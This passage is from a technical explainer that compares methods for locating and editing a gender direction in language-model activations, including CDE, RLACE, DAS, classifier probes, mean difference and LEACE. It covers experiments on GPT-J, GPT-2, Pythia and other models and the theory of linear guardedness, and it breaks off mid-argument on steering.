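Σ [KL(N(A) ‖ N_d(A, B)) + KL(N_d(A, B) ‖ N(A))],

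summed over the training pairs.

An invented example shows why Roger used both orders. Suppose the intended output gives "her" 60%, "his" 2% and all other words 38%, but the output after the swap gives 40%, 22% and 38%. The first term is about 0.20 and comes from the fall in "her". The other is about 0.37 and comes from the rise in "his". Together they penalize making a likely word unlikely and making an unlikely word likely, the two mistakes Roger wanted to avoid. Training on single words also worked, but comparing whole distributions gives more information per pair, and it meant he didn't have to write down the expected answers.

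The classifier is trained only on activations, so it can pick up information that GPT-J doesn't use. CDE is less prone to this because changing an unused component has no effect on the output. But CDE fits 4,096 numbers to sentences from only five patterns, so it may find a vector that switches the answers on those patterns for some reason other than gender. DAS, a closely related method, has the same risk.

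CDE took about 15 minutes on one A100, a data-center graphics processor. RLACE usually took a few hours.

### Which directions carried over

| Direction | Harder English sentences | French sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Failed | Failed |
| Unembedding difference, "she" minus "he" | Failed | Failed |
| Gradient of "she" over "he" | Failed | Failed |
| RLACE | Carried over | Carried over somewhat |
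| CDE | Carried over | Carried over |

On the harder prompts, the classifier direction was almost as bad as the unembedding difference and the gradient, neither of which requires labeled sentences. But this failure is weak evidence about whether gender transfers, because the classifier direction never had much control over pronouns. In *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, the earlier write-up on GPT-2, deleting the classifier direction barely changed the pronouns even on the training sentences.

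A direction that is only moderately wrong does badly in a swap for a geometric reason. Suppose two paired activations differ by g along the unit vector u, and this is the only difference that matters for gender. Swapping along another unit vector d, at an angle θ to u, moves the activation by g·cos θ along d. Of this movement, g·cos²θ is along u and g·cos θ·sin θ is perpendicular to it.

Roger measured a cosine similarity of 0.6 between the classifier and RLACE directions in GPT-2. At that similarity, the swap transfers only 36% of the gender difference and also moves the activation by 48% of g in a direction unrelated to gender. At a similarity of 0.3, the swap transfers 9%.

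This fits a pattern Roger noticed at layer 7, where methods scored higher when their directions were more similar to CDE's. He took this as weak evidence that there is only one good direction. The evidence is weak because CDE was trained on the swap itself, and directions close to any good direction should also score fairly well. A different good direction could still exist further from CDE's.

CDE's lead over RLACE is less certain than the original charts suggested. In reply to a reader who was surprised that RLACE did so well, Roger said that RLACE was too slow for him to experiment with much and that its results varied between runs, while CDE was much more consistent. He thought RLACE's result at layer 7 might have been bad luck, and he promised to put less emphasis on the claim that CDE was better.

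CDE also outperformed the other methods when Roger projected the direction out instead of swapping along it. This is better evidence for CDE than its swap scores, because he trained it only on swaps. If training had just found a vector that happened to pass the swap test, there would be little reason to expect it to work in a projection.

The result on the Arden sentences suggests that GPT-J uses at least partly the same direction for gender that is stated and gender that it infers. All the training cues were explicit, yet a direction learned from them could switch a pronoun that the model had inferred from dancing or fighting.

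Roger concluded from the French result that the direction doesn't just swap tokens. Later evidence on other concepts makes a shared representation plausible. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025) inserted activations from one translation prompt into another. This could change the concept the model was translating without changing the output language, and vice versa. Averaging a concept's representation over several languages even improved the translations. However, the paper moved whole activations, so its result doesn't establish that one direction is enough. Its concepts were also the meanings of words to be translated, not the gender of a person in a sentence.

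There were also only eleven test patterns. Filling one pattern with twenty different verbs gives twenty scores, but they mostly repeat the same test. Roger thought his data was too weak to prove or disprove that CDE had found a direction that mostly captures gender in GPT-J.

### Effects on politics and facts

Roger used political and factual prompts as controls. The political prompts had the form "A state which is Republican is said to be", where the answer is "red", or the same sentence with "Democrat", where the answer is "blue". For the factual prompts, he generated obvious truths and falsehoods with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave GPT-J five true statements, such as that the capital of France is Paris, or five false ones, such as that it is London, followed by a sixth statement to complete.

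A gender direction should have a success rate near 0 on politics and facts. When Roger projected out the gender directions at layer 7, RLACE scored slightly higher than CDE on both, so it did slightly more damage. This small difference at one layer is weak evidence because RLACE varied between runs, but it is consistent with the GPT-2 samples, in which the RLACE projection also changed text unrelated to gender.

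He also trained CDE directions for these subjects. The political one didn't work well and had side effects on the gender tests. Roger had written only a third as many political sentences as gender ones, and he suspected the set was too small or too noisy, or that GPT-J has no clear direction for the concept. The side effects may also be partly due to the wording of the tests. "Blue" is the Democratic answer in the political sentences and the male answer in the favorite-color sentences, so a vector that changes the probability of "blue" could affect both.

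The factual direction worked somewhat and had only minor side effects. It carried over to unseen facts only when Roger took it from the middle of the network. He guessed that it represented something like a prompt full of false statements, but said it might have picked up a pattern in the words that complete false facts.

These mixed results make the gender result a little more convincing. If CDE could force any distinction onto a single direction that also worked on new sentences, it should have succeeded with politics too. Roger similarly argued that CDE doesn't just "make up" concepts. But the comparison is not fair, because the gender data were larger and cleaner.

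### Clusters, and a direction that turns between layers

When Roger plotted the test sentences along the directions, the values formed several clusters but had no pattern that was easy to interpret. He didn't see female sentences on one side of some value and male sentences on the other, as he would if gender were a simple coordinate along d.

An invented example with two sentence patterns shows how a swap could still work. In the first pattern, male sentences have the value 0 along d and female sentences have 2. In the second, male sentences have 3 and female sentences have 5. No threshold separates the genders, and the best one classifies only three of the four groups correctly. But each swap is within a pair of sentences that share a pattern, so it changes 0 to 2 or 3 to 5, which is correct in both patterns.

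Projection is more disruptive here. Setting every value to the median, 2.5, removes the difference within each pair, but it also moves the male sentences of the first pattern by 2.5. That is more than the gender difference itself, and it may give those sentences a value that never occurs in sentences of that kind. Steering by +2 would make the male sentences of both patterns look female, but setting them all to a single "female" value would be right for at most one pattern.

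A second dimension can separate male from female sentences across both patterns. If it is 0 for the first pattern and 1 for the other, the quantity (first coordinate − 3 × second coordinate) is 0 for every male sentence and 2 for every female one. Roger also tried his methods with two directions at once and got clearer results. The gender sentences formed two clusters, and in each cluster a straight line separated female from male. He suggested that clusters like these might explain why a classifier struggles to find the right direction. They also gave some support to the "polytopes" view, on which a network behaves linearly only within a cluster of activations.

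A direction that works within the cluster of the training sentences could fail on a harder prompt that falls in another cluster, even if the model also represents gender linearly there. Using more directions might help, but it also makes the swap test easier to pass, so a better score would be weaker evidence that the directions carry only gender.

The gender direction also changed from layer to layer. The change appeared continuous, but directions at different layers could have small cosine similarities. If the direction turned by 4 degrees per layer in the same plane, the cosine similarity would be 0.998 between neighboring layers but only 0.5 between layers 15 apart. By the formula for swaps, a direction from one of those two layers would transfer only a quarter of the gender difference at the other. Anyone who uses a gender direction therefore has to find it at the layer where they will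 use it.

It also explains the poor results for "she" minus "he", a direction that worked on simple sentences at the last layer but failed in the middle of the network. The logit lens, a popular technique for reading a model's intermediate state, applies the unembedding vectors to earlier layers as if they were the last. Roger concluded that GPT-J's confidence in "she" doesn't simply grow along one constant direction across layers, and that more of the computation happens in directions perpendicular to it.

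### GPT-2 and other model sizes

Roger repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has about a quarter of GPT-J's parameters. The results for gender were about the same overall, but the classifier direction and the gradient, the simpler methods, worked better than they had in GPT-J. The gradient worked almost as well as RLACE on the simpler tests, though it didn't carry over as well to the others. Someone who had tested only on sentences like "She took" might have concluded that the two methods were nearly interchangeable.

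The direction for true and false facts worked less well in GPT-2 than in GPT-J. Roger hoped that much larger models, which probably have crisper concepts, might have single directions for more complex concepts. Two models are too few to establish such a trend, and these two differed in more than size.

He also used GPT-2 XL to look for a gender direction without pairs. He searched for the direction whose removal makes the model worst at choosing between "her" and "his" after prompts like "She forgot", while leaving its output on unrelated text unchanged. The training loss was the average log-probability of the correct answers, minus that of the incorrect ones, plus a symmetrized KL divergence on the unrelated text. The resulting direction never came close to CDE's, which always did better at closing the gap on new sentences.

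The loss may be the cause. If the log-odds of "her" over "his" start at +3, ideal removal brings them to 0 and lowers the loss by 3, but pushing them to −10 lowers it by 13. Training therefore rewards a direction that makes the correct answer extremely unlikely on a few prompts, even though this does not remove gender. Roger named this incentive as a main weakness, along with how little information the loss provides.

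A reader who had recently trained a suite of models for interpretability research, ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, suggested trying the experiments across model sizes. Roger tried this for gender and saw no clear trend, though he thought larger benchmarks might reveal one. On average, "she" minus "he" worked slightly better in the smaller models. In larger models, the direction sometimes changed radically from one region of layers to another, unlike the continuous turn he had described before.

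The small models did as well on French as the large ones, which surprised him. This result counts somewhat against the idea that a gender direction carries over to French only in larger models, which have more abstract concepts. Perhaps even small models use a shared representation of gender across languages, or the French sentences may have been easier than they seemed.

This follow-up also included the mean difference, which Roger found was "pretty close to RLACE" in practice and took very little compute. The geometry of deletion gives a reason to expect the two methods to perform similarly. RLACE is hard to recommend for this purpose, because a few hours of adversarial training gave about the same result as subtracting one average from another.

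### Web text and bias benchmarks

Two further experiments later made Roger less excited about CDE, and he added a note saying so to the top of his write-up.

For one of them, he automatically swapped the pronouns and names in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, to produce paired texts. CDE worked much less well on these pairs, but removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well. He gave LEACE and the mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues as examples of this approach.

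The note gives no figures and leaves open whether Roger trained new directions on the web text or applied the ones from his short sentences. If he applied the old ones, the CDE direction failed to carry over from templates to natural text, as one might fear given its flexibility. If he trained new ones, the pairs may have been poor. Changing "she" to "he" but not "actress" to "actor" gives a text with contradictory cues, and CDE then has to reproduce the model's entire output on that text, including any effects of the contradiction. A swap also requires the two texts to line up token by token, and a longer or shorter name can break the alignment. The mean difference doesn't need this alignment, and averaging over many texts tends to cancel errors unrelated to gender.

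On either reading, doing best on short test sentences was a poor guide to doing best on web text. CDE had been the strongest method on the harder English prompts and in French. Those prompts were harder because of their wording, indirect cues or language, but they were still short. For example, "Arden loves to dance, but" mentions one person and one activity, so no second person's pronoun can interfere, and the cue is close to the answer. The original experiment therefore supports transfer to short, indirect prompts but provides little evidence about long prompts with distractors. Web text contains long passages and several people at once, but an overall result on it can't separate their effects from those of imperfect pairs.

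In the other experiment, Roger projected out the gender direction and tested the model on gender-bias benchmarks. The projection didn't consistently reduce the bias. This is surprising given the result on the Arden sentences, which also rely on a stereotype. If one direction carried all the gender that GPT-J infers from stereotypes, removing it should have made the model treat "he" and "she" more evenly on other stereotypes too.

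Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Associations with professions, for example, may lie along directions that a few sentences about dancing and fighting don't involve. Some gender information may also survive the projection, as it did in GPT-2, which kept most of its pronoun preference after a linear classifier had fallen to chance. Or the benchmarks may measure things other than pronoun choice. Roger's note doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it does show that success on the Arden prompts doesn't mean the same edit will reliably reduce bias.

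## Seven methods compared on "he" or "she" after a name

Roger judged his methods on a handful of sentence patterns that he had written himself. In February 2024, Arora and colleagues published a larger comparison of seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks, one of which is choosing "he" or "she" after a name. They used nine open Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The classifier direction had failed in GPT-J, but in the largest Pythia model, swapping along it shifted the pronoun 2.6 times as far as swapping along the mean difference.

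### The task and the score

The gender task pairs "John walked because" with "Jane walked because", where the next word should be "he" or "she". A program fills a template with names and verbs to generate 200 pairs for training and 50 for testing. Each pair counts twice, once from John to Jane and once from Jane to John, which makes 400 training and 100 test examples. No test sentence appears in the training set, but its name and verb may both appear there in other combinations.

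The edit is again the one-dimensional swap, which replaces the component along d with the one from the paired sentence. Roger edited every token position at once with one direction. Arora and colleagues edited one position at a time, such as the name or "because", and fitted a separate direction for each position and layer. They took the best position's score at each layer and averaged these scores over the layers. A method's score therefore doesn't drop when the model moves gender information from the name to a later word.

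The score is the log odds-ratio, which measures how far a swap shifts the log-odds toward the other answer. If the odds are 20 to 1 for "he" before a swap and 4 to 1 for "she" after it, the score is log(20 × 4) ≈ 4.4. Roger clipped his success rate at 1, but this score has no upper limit. A swap that makes "she" far more likely than it is after "Jane walked because" therefore scores higher than one that exactly reproduces the odds after that prompt.

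### Training a direction on the answer

Four of the methods use labels: a linear classifier, the mean difference, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and distributed alignment search (DAS). Two others don't use labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the first component, and k-means sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the difference between their centers. The baseline is a random vector.

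DAS is the only one of the seven that uses the model's output. It starts from a random d, performs the swap on training pairs, and adjusts d by gradient descent to minimize

−Σ log P(answer of the other sentence | swapped activation).

Roger's CDE penalizes overshooting because it compares the whole next-word distribution with that of the other sentence, while DAS rewards overshooting. If "she" has a probability of 0.40 after the real Jane sentence, a swap that also produces 0.40 has a DAS loss of 0.92, and one that produces 0.90 has a DAS loss of 0.11.

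A direction trained this way can also produce effects unrelated to the concept. Suppose the two activations in a pair differ by a vector of length L in the direction p, and that moving along some perpendicular direction q makes "give" more likely relative to "dog". Let d = (p + q)/√2, which is halfway between p and q. The swap then moves the activation by (L/√2)d = (L/2)(p + q), which includes a shift of L/2 along q. For the reverse pair, the shift has the opposite sign and makes "give" less likely relative to "dog". If L is large enough, d therefore links gender to an arbitrary pair of words.

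Arora and colleagues measured this danger with a control task. They kept the John and Jane sentences but replaced the answer "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", and trained DAS again. Nothing in English connects a man's name with "dog", so a high score here comes from the method's flexibility. They define a method's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. In case studies of two other tasks, DAS found an effect even in a freshly initialized model that had not yet learned any English.

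### Does gender follow the average?

These results are for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The last row is an upper comparison, in which the whole activation at one position comes from the other sentence.

| Method | Odds-ratio, all tasks | Odds-ratio, gender | Selectivity, all tasks | Selectivity, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 4.18 | 2.48 | 3.15 |
| Classifier | 3.42 | 3.58 | 3.79 | 4.08 |
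| Mean difference | 2.91 | 1.37 | 2.85 | 1.99 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Random vector | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Whole activation | 4.20 | 3.81 | 4.36 | 4.20 |

Measured by odds-ratio, the methods rank in the same order for gender as they do on average, apart from a tie between the two methods that don't use labels. But the gaps between the methods are very different.

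Averaged over all tasks, swapping one DAS direction has an effect of 9.95, more than twice that of swapping the entire activation. A direction that only carried the concept from one sentence to the other could hardly do that, so much of the effect must be overshoot. The worst cases are tasks that pair a sentence like "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", which should continue with "ever", with the same sentence starting with "The", which should continue with "never". DAS scores 14.01 there and the whole activation 6.02, but the selectivity of DAS is only 0.73, which means it could shift the model between "dog" and "give" almost as well as between the real answers.

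On gender, DAS scores 4.18, only slightly more than the whole activation, and about three quarters of that score remains after the control. This makes the DAS direction for gender more credible than the method's average results suggest.

The classifier's lead in selectivity is less solid. It has higher selectivity for gender than DAS in five of the nine models, but DAS leads in the other four, including the 2.8-billion-parameter model, by 4.21 to 2.63. The control words also add some noise. The classifier's selectivity on gender (4.08) is higher than its odds-ratio (3.58), which is possible only if the swap moved "dog" and "give" in the direction *opposite* to the control task's target. Swapping the whole activation gives a similar excess. Presumably the model assigns "give" a slightly lower probability, relative to "dog", after "Jane walked because" than after "John walked because". Another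 pair of control words might have made selectivity lower than the odds-ratio instead.

The mean difference does much worse on gender than on average, achieving 38% of the classifier's log odds-ratio on gender compared with 85% over all tasks. Swapping along the classifier direction multiplies the odds of the other pronoun by about 36, while swapping along the mean difference multiplies them by about 4. The classifier beats the mean difference on gender in all nine models, so the result is not specific to one model size.

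### Why the classifier did better this time

In GPT-2, deleting a classifier direction left most of the pronoun preference in place, and in GPT-J the classifier direction failed on harder prompts. Arora and colleagues' experiment differs from these in several ways, but they deliberately varied only the classifier's regularization.

Regularization adds a penalty to the training loss for large weights, here (λ/2)|w|². They tuned it on the three smallest models and measured the average odds-ratio over all tasks:

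| Direction | 14M | 31M | 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, no penalty | 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| Classifier, best λ | 1.18 | 2.26 | 2.70 |
| Classifier, λ = 10,000 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 2.57 |
| Mean difference | 1.04 | 1.80 | 2.12 |

The classifier does worse than the mean difference in all three models without a penalty, though the gap is negligible at 31 million parameters, and better in all three with a well-chosen penalty. Tuning therefore explains the reversal in the small models. The classifier was scored on the tuning sentences and the mean difference on the test sentences, but the same templates generated both.

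Arora and colleagues leave open why the penalty helps. Part of the answer follows from the loss. Write the labels as y = ±1 and let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. At the minimum,

λw = Σ y(1 − p)h,

where the sum runs over the training activations h. As λ grows, w shrinks toward zero and every p approaches 1/2. The right side then approaches ½Σ yh, which for classes of equal size is a multiple of Δμ. A very strongly penalized classifier *is* the mean difference, up to its length. A moderate penalty gives something in between, and the scores in the table peak in between.

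The gender scores at 6.9 billion parameters are consistent with this. The classifier scores 3.58 with λ = 1,000,000 and 2.36 with ten times that penalty, while the mean difference scores 1.37. Arora and colleagues did not run an unpenalized classifier at this size, so the claim that it would have done badly on gender is an extrapolation. Roger had also varied the regularization in GPT-2 and seen no change, but he was deleting the direction, not swapping along it.

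The variety of the names probably matters too. At 6.9 billion parameters, the classifier and the mean difference score nearly the same in tasks that always contrast the same pair of words, such as "No" and "The" or "that" and "who". In the "ever" task, for example, they score 6.09 and 6.10. The classifier scores higher where the contrasted words change from pair to pair. In one version of the task with a plural or singular noun before "themselves" or "himself", it scores 4.48 and the mean difference scores 2.23. Names also change from pair to pair. "John" and "Jane" differ in more than gender, and a swap along d also carries over any other differences that lie along d. Unlike the mean difference, a classifier gives low weight to directions in which the names *within* each gender vary a lot. This explanation is inferred from a pattern in the published scores, and rerunning the gender task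 with a single pair of names could test it. If it is right, the classifier's advantage would be smaller for "She took" and "He took", because those pairs always contrast the same two words.

The type of edit is a weaker explanation. A deletion succeeds only if it removes the whole gap between the genders, which is hard for a classifier direction, while a swap only has to change what the later layers use. This could help reconcile the result with GPT-2, but not with GPT-J, where Roger also used swaps. The two experiments do differ in how the classifiers were trained. Roger trained one classifier on all token positions together, while here each position had its own, which is likely to fit better. But neither experiment isolates the effect of this difference.

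Unlike the GPT-J comparison, this one doesn't test transfer. The training and test sentences share one template, with one named person, a verb and "because", so a direction could exploit any regularity of that template and still score perfectly. The scores don't measure how the classifier direction would do on "Arden loves to dance, but" or on French prompts, and the GPT-J classifier failed on both. The two results may be compatible because a tuned classifier direction works well on its own template but carries over badly. Checking this would require testing the same tuned classifier on both kinds of prompt.

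### Why LDA barely beat a random vector

LDA uses the same labels as the classifier but scores only 0.05 on gender. Arora and colleagues don't explain this result, but LDA's formula suggests a reason. The LDA direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where the within-class covariance Σ is estimated from the training activations. Each activation in the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers, but with 400 examples in two classes, the estimated covariance can show variation in at most 398 directions. The estimated variance in all the others is zero, so the estimate has no inverse and the software has to work around that.

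Directions with a tiny estimated variance cause a similar problem. Suppose the true averages for the two genders differ by 4 along one direction, with a variance of 4, so LDA gives it a weight of 4/4 = 1. Along another direction the true averages are equal, but the sample averages happen to be 0.01 apart and the estimated variance is 0.0001, so LDA gives it a weight of 0.01/0.0001 = 100. With hundreds of such directions, the LDA vector mostly reflects chance differences in the sample, and swapping along it has about as much effect as swapping along a random vector.

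Too few examples can't fully explain the failure, since LDA also fails in the smallest model, where activations have only 128 numbers. Templates worsen the shortage because the model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "John" is the same whatever word comes next. At that position, 400 examples contain only as many different activations as there are names.

Adding a constant c to every variance before inverting would fix the example. With c = 1, the weights become 4/5 = 0.8 and 0.01/1.0001 ≈ 0.01. A large c brings the LDA direction close to the mean difference, just as a large λ does for the classifier. So LDA's failure and the tuned classifier's success may have the same cause, which is how much weight each method gives to directions with little variance. LDA does better on two tasks where a verb must agree with a singular or plural noun, scoring above 2 in the largest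 model.

### Pronoun directions from the weights

All the trained methods depend on example sentences. One can also start from the answer and work backward through the model's weights. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) call their version of this observable propagation. An "observable" is any fixed weighted sum of logits, such as logit(she) − logit(he). If a component multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the observable is n·(Wx), then

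n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x.

So Wᵀn is the direction in the component's *input* that determines the observable.

For an attention head, W is the matrix that maps the attended token's content to the head's output. Suppose a head reads gender from the first coordinate of its input, triples it and writes it to the second coordinate, and the final "she" minus "he" vector, n = (0, 1), reads the second coordinate. Then Wᵀn = (3, 0). Using (0, 1) as the gender direction before this head would miss gender completely, because gender is still in the first coordinate. This is one way "she" minus "he" can work at the last layer and fail in the middle of the network, as it did in GPT-J. The matrix for a path through several heads is the product of their matrices. For the nonlinear parts of the model, Dunefsky and Cohan use the gradient at a suitable point.

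They applied the method to GPT-Neo-1.3B with 200 names in three short templates, such as "So, [NAME] really is a great friend, isn't". For one path, through heads in layers 6, 9 and 13, the projection of the name's activation onto the path's direction accounted for about 94.5% of the variance in the difference between the "she" and "he" logits (r² ≈ 0.945). Linear regression needed 60 labeled prompts to do as well. A mean difference from 60 prompts reached an r² of 0.899.

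The directions for "she" against "he" and for "her" against "him" were almost the same, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98 in three of the heads. More surprisingly, the directions for pronouns and occupations were also almost the same. Dunefsky and Cohan defined an observable that compares "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" with "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor" after prompts like "My friend [NAME] is an excellent". The direction for this observable had a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the pronoun direction. On a million tokens of varied text, the tokens with the highest values along the occupation direction were mostly female names, and "husband", "brother" and "his" were among the lowest. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same gender feature to predict pronouns and occupations.

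The high similarity calls for some caution because both paths begin with the same two heads. A head passes on only a limited part of its input, here at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions, so any two observables traced back through it land in the same small subspace and will look more alike than two random vectors would. The similarity between unrelated words traced through the same heads would be a fairer baseline. The tokens with the highest and lowest values are better evidence that this is a direction for gender.

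These correlations show that the directions can be used for readout, but not that they can be used for control, and they come from short sentences about one named person. The method also treats attention as fixed, so it describes what a head does with a name it attends to, but not what determines which name that is. One head in layer 18 had the largest direction vector for "she" against "he", but replacing its output with the output from a paired prompt had little effect. Dunefsky and Cohan suspect that the head's attention explains this. In a text with a man and a woman, the pronoun could depend on which person is attended to.

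Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, also start from the weights but go on to edit the model. Singular value decomposition splits a head's matrix into separate channels. Each channel k has an input direction uₖ, an output direction vₖ and a strength σₖ, and the head's output is

Σ σₖ(x·uₖ)vₖ,

where x is the attention-weighted average of what the head reads. The output direction is fixed, so one can list the words it promotes before running any text. Only x·uₖ depends on the prompt.

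They looked for gender channels in GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". One channel in layer 10 promotes "her", "she" and "herself". Its average input value was −0.27 on prompts about men and +0.65 on prompts about women. A channel in layer 11 promotes much the same words and is more than twice as strong, but its averages were 0.76 for men and 0.77 for women, so it plays no part in choosing the pronoun. Someone choosing a gender direction by vocabulary alone might well have picked the layer 11 channel.

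For the edit, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the input values of all the gender channels with the averages for the other gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. Their main text says that such edits flip the pronoun "with perfect accuracy", but this holds only when they also amplify the channels:

| Amplification | "He" prompts that flip to "she" | "She" prompts that flip to "he" |
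|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 times | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 times | 100% | 100% |

Without amplification, the average preference for the right pronoun fell from +2.53 to −1.10 on the "he" prompts but only from +2.84 to +1.01 on the "she" prompts. This asymmetry is odd because the two edits are equal and opposite on average. The shifts of 3.63 and 1.83 are on the same scale as the log odds-ratio and in the range that the classifier and the mean difference reached in a Pythia model of similar size (3.89 and 1.52). At its natural strength, the set of channels therefore controls the pronoun about as well as a single direction found from sentences. At 20 times the natural strength, the preference on the "he" prompts fell to −42. This shows that the final layer turns these vectors into "she", which one could already tell from the weights, but it is poor evidence about how the model normally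 chooses a pronoun.

Ahmad and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, edit only the end of the model, where no later layer processes the change. They edit several channels together, in one small model, on prompts that all have the same form.

Vectors taken from the weights don't come from sentences, but both studies used sentences to select them, so the methods could still overfit to a template. Dunefsky and Cohan chose their paths by comparing pairs of prompts, and Ahmad and colleagues trained the weighting of their channels on 1,000 examples of the pronoun task. The prompts in the two studies are nearly identical, each a remark about a named friend that ends in "isn't". A model may well use other heads when the name is a paragraph away, in which case the vectors to test would be the ones for those heads.

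## What the difference of means guarantees for removal and for steering

The mean difference Δμ did about as well as RLACE on gender in GPT-J and still worked reasonably well on web text, but in the Pythia models a tuned classifier direction moved the pronoun further. Two mathematical results still set Δμ apart from other directions. A linear edit must remove Δμ to keep every linear classifier from detecting gender, and removing Δμ is enough. Δμ is also the safest direction to steer along when nobody knows which direction the model uses. Both results depend on conditions that can fail on harder prompts.

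### Why equal averages defeat linear classifiers

*LEACE*, which introduces the closed-form edit of the same name, proves that activations are "linearly guarded" against gender exactly when the female and male averages are equal. Activations are linearly guarded if no linear predictor, which gives each activation h a score b + w·h, has a lower average loss than the best constant score. This must hold for every convex loss, including those used in logistic regression and support vector machines.

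Equal averages are enough because of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average input. For any w and b, the average loss over the female activations is therefore at least the loss at their average score, b + w·μ_F, and the average loss over the male activations is at least the loss at b + w·μ_M. If the two averages are equal, these scores are also equal, so the predictor does no better than one that always outputs that score.

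To see that equal averages are also necessary, start logistic regression from the best constant predictor, where w = 0. If a fraction π of the activations are female, this predictor gives every activation a probability π of being female. With y = 1 for female and y = 0 for male, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

average of (π − y)h = −π(1 − π)(μ_F − μ_M).

This is zero only if the averages are equal. If they differ, moving w slightly toward Δμ gives a linear classifier with lower loss than the constant predictor.

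The theorem covers convex losses, not accuracy. Suppose that every man has a score of 0, 90% of women have a score of 1, and the other 10% have a score of −9. Both averages are 0, but with equal numbers of men and women, a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a random woman scores higher than a random man. In this example, AUROC is 90%. Such cases depend on a few extreme values, a weakness that Haghighatkhah and colleagues also noted in mean projection.

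### The smallest edit that equalizes the averages

A linear edit equalizes the averages exactly when it maps Δμ to zero. This condition determines which difference has to disappear, but not where the activations end up. LEACE uses this freedom to change the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the class difference there, and undoes the rescaling. For two classes, with Σ for the covariance of all the activations and μ for their mean, the formula simplifies to

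h − Δμ · [Δμ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [Δμ·Σ⁻¹Δμ].

So LEACE moves each activation along Δμ, by a distance that depends on its score along the classifier direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ. It therefore combines the two directions that behaved differently in the two-dimensional example. The classifier score measures how female or male an activation is, and the edit subtracts the corresponding multiple of Δμ. Afterwards, every activation has the same classifier score. Deleting the classifier direction also achieves this, but it moves the activations along a different line, and the female and male averages still differ.

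In that example, Δμ = (4, 1) and the classifier weights are (1, 16). An activation 4 units from the overall mean along the first coordinate moves by 3.9 units when Δμ is projected out, but by only 0.8 under LEACE. The first coordinate varies a lot within each gender, so this activation is weak evidence of gender, and LEACE leaves most of that variation in place.

The size of the edit matters in a real model. *LEACE* compares its edit with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also equalizes the averages but does not adjust for correlations between features. Removing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised the prediction loss from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Predicting each token from its frequency alone would give a loss of 2.90, and removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An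 experiment that used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

The edits in this experiment had to be computed one layer at a time, starting from the bottom, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. Edits computed separately on the unedited model may fail when applied together. Removing gender at several layers at once requires the same layer-by-layer procedure.

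### Gender and profession in short biographies

For gender, *LEACE* uses short biographies and vectors from the last layer of BERT, the same kind of data as in the RLACE paper. After the edit, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. RLACE came close to this result but took about a hundred times as long.

The experiment also tested a classifier that predicts professions from the vectors. For each profession, it measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier labels correctly. The bias score is the root mean square of these gaps over all professions.

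| Vectors and profession classifier | Accuracy on profession | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The edit reduced the correlation between the gap in each profession and the proportion of women in it from 0.867 to 0.392. But refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors brought back most of the gap, even though the vectors were still linearly guarded against gender.

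The theorem allows this because it requires equal averages over the whole dataset, not within each profession. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and that 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, while the proportions for men are reversed. One coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and another records gender perfectly. The average of the profession coordinate is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so LEACE lowers it by 0.3 for every woman and raises it by 0.3 for every man. Both averages are now 0.5, but the edit has created a gender difference within each profession. For example, female nurses now have a value of 0.7 and male nurses a value of 1.3, although both had a value of 1 before.

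*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes guardedness over a whole dataset from guardedness within each group that matters for the task. Guardedness over the whole dataset would not ensure that a language model treats men and women equally after "The nurse said that". Contrastive pairs that mention the same profession avoid the problem in this example.

### Steering when the model's direction is unknown

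The later layers may use a direction that no classifier has found. Nora Belrose, who led the work on LEACE, addresses this case in a blog post for the research organization EleutherAI. Suppose the later layers depend on gender through a linear score β·h + α, where h is the activation. Adding a·u to h, with u of length 1, changes the score by a(β·u). The best u would be parallel to β, but β is unknown, so one can look for the u that does best in the worst case.

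Belrose's only assumption about β is that the model's score predicts the researcher's gender labels with lower loss than the best constant. This assumption is weak because it can hold even if the labels contain errors and the model's concept only correlates with the researcher's. For example, the model might track typically female names while the labels record whether the text is about a woman.

It follows that β·Δμ > 0. Otherwise, the average score of the female sentences would be no higher than that of the male ones, and by Jensen's inequality the predictor could not beat a constant. This step also requires the loss to fall whenever a score moves toward its correct label, as the usual classification losses do. Conversely, every β with β·Δμ > 0 can meet the assumption after a suitable rescaling and shift. The assumption therefore excludes only the half of all possible directions for which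 β·Δμ ≤ 0.

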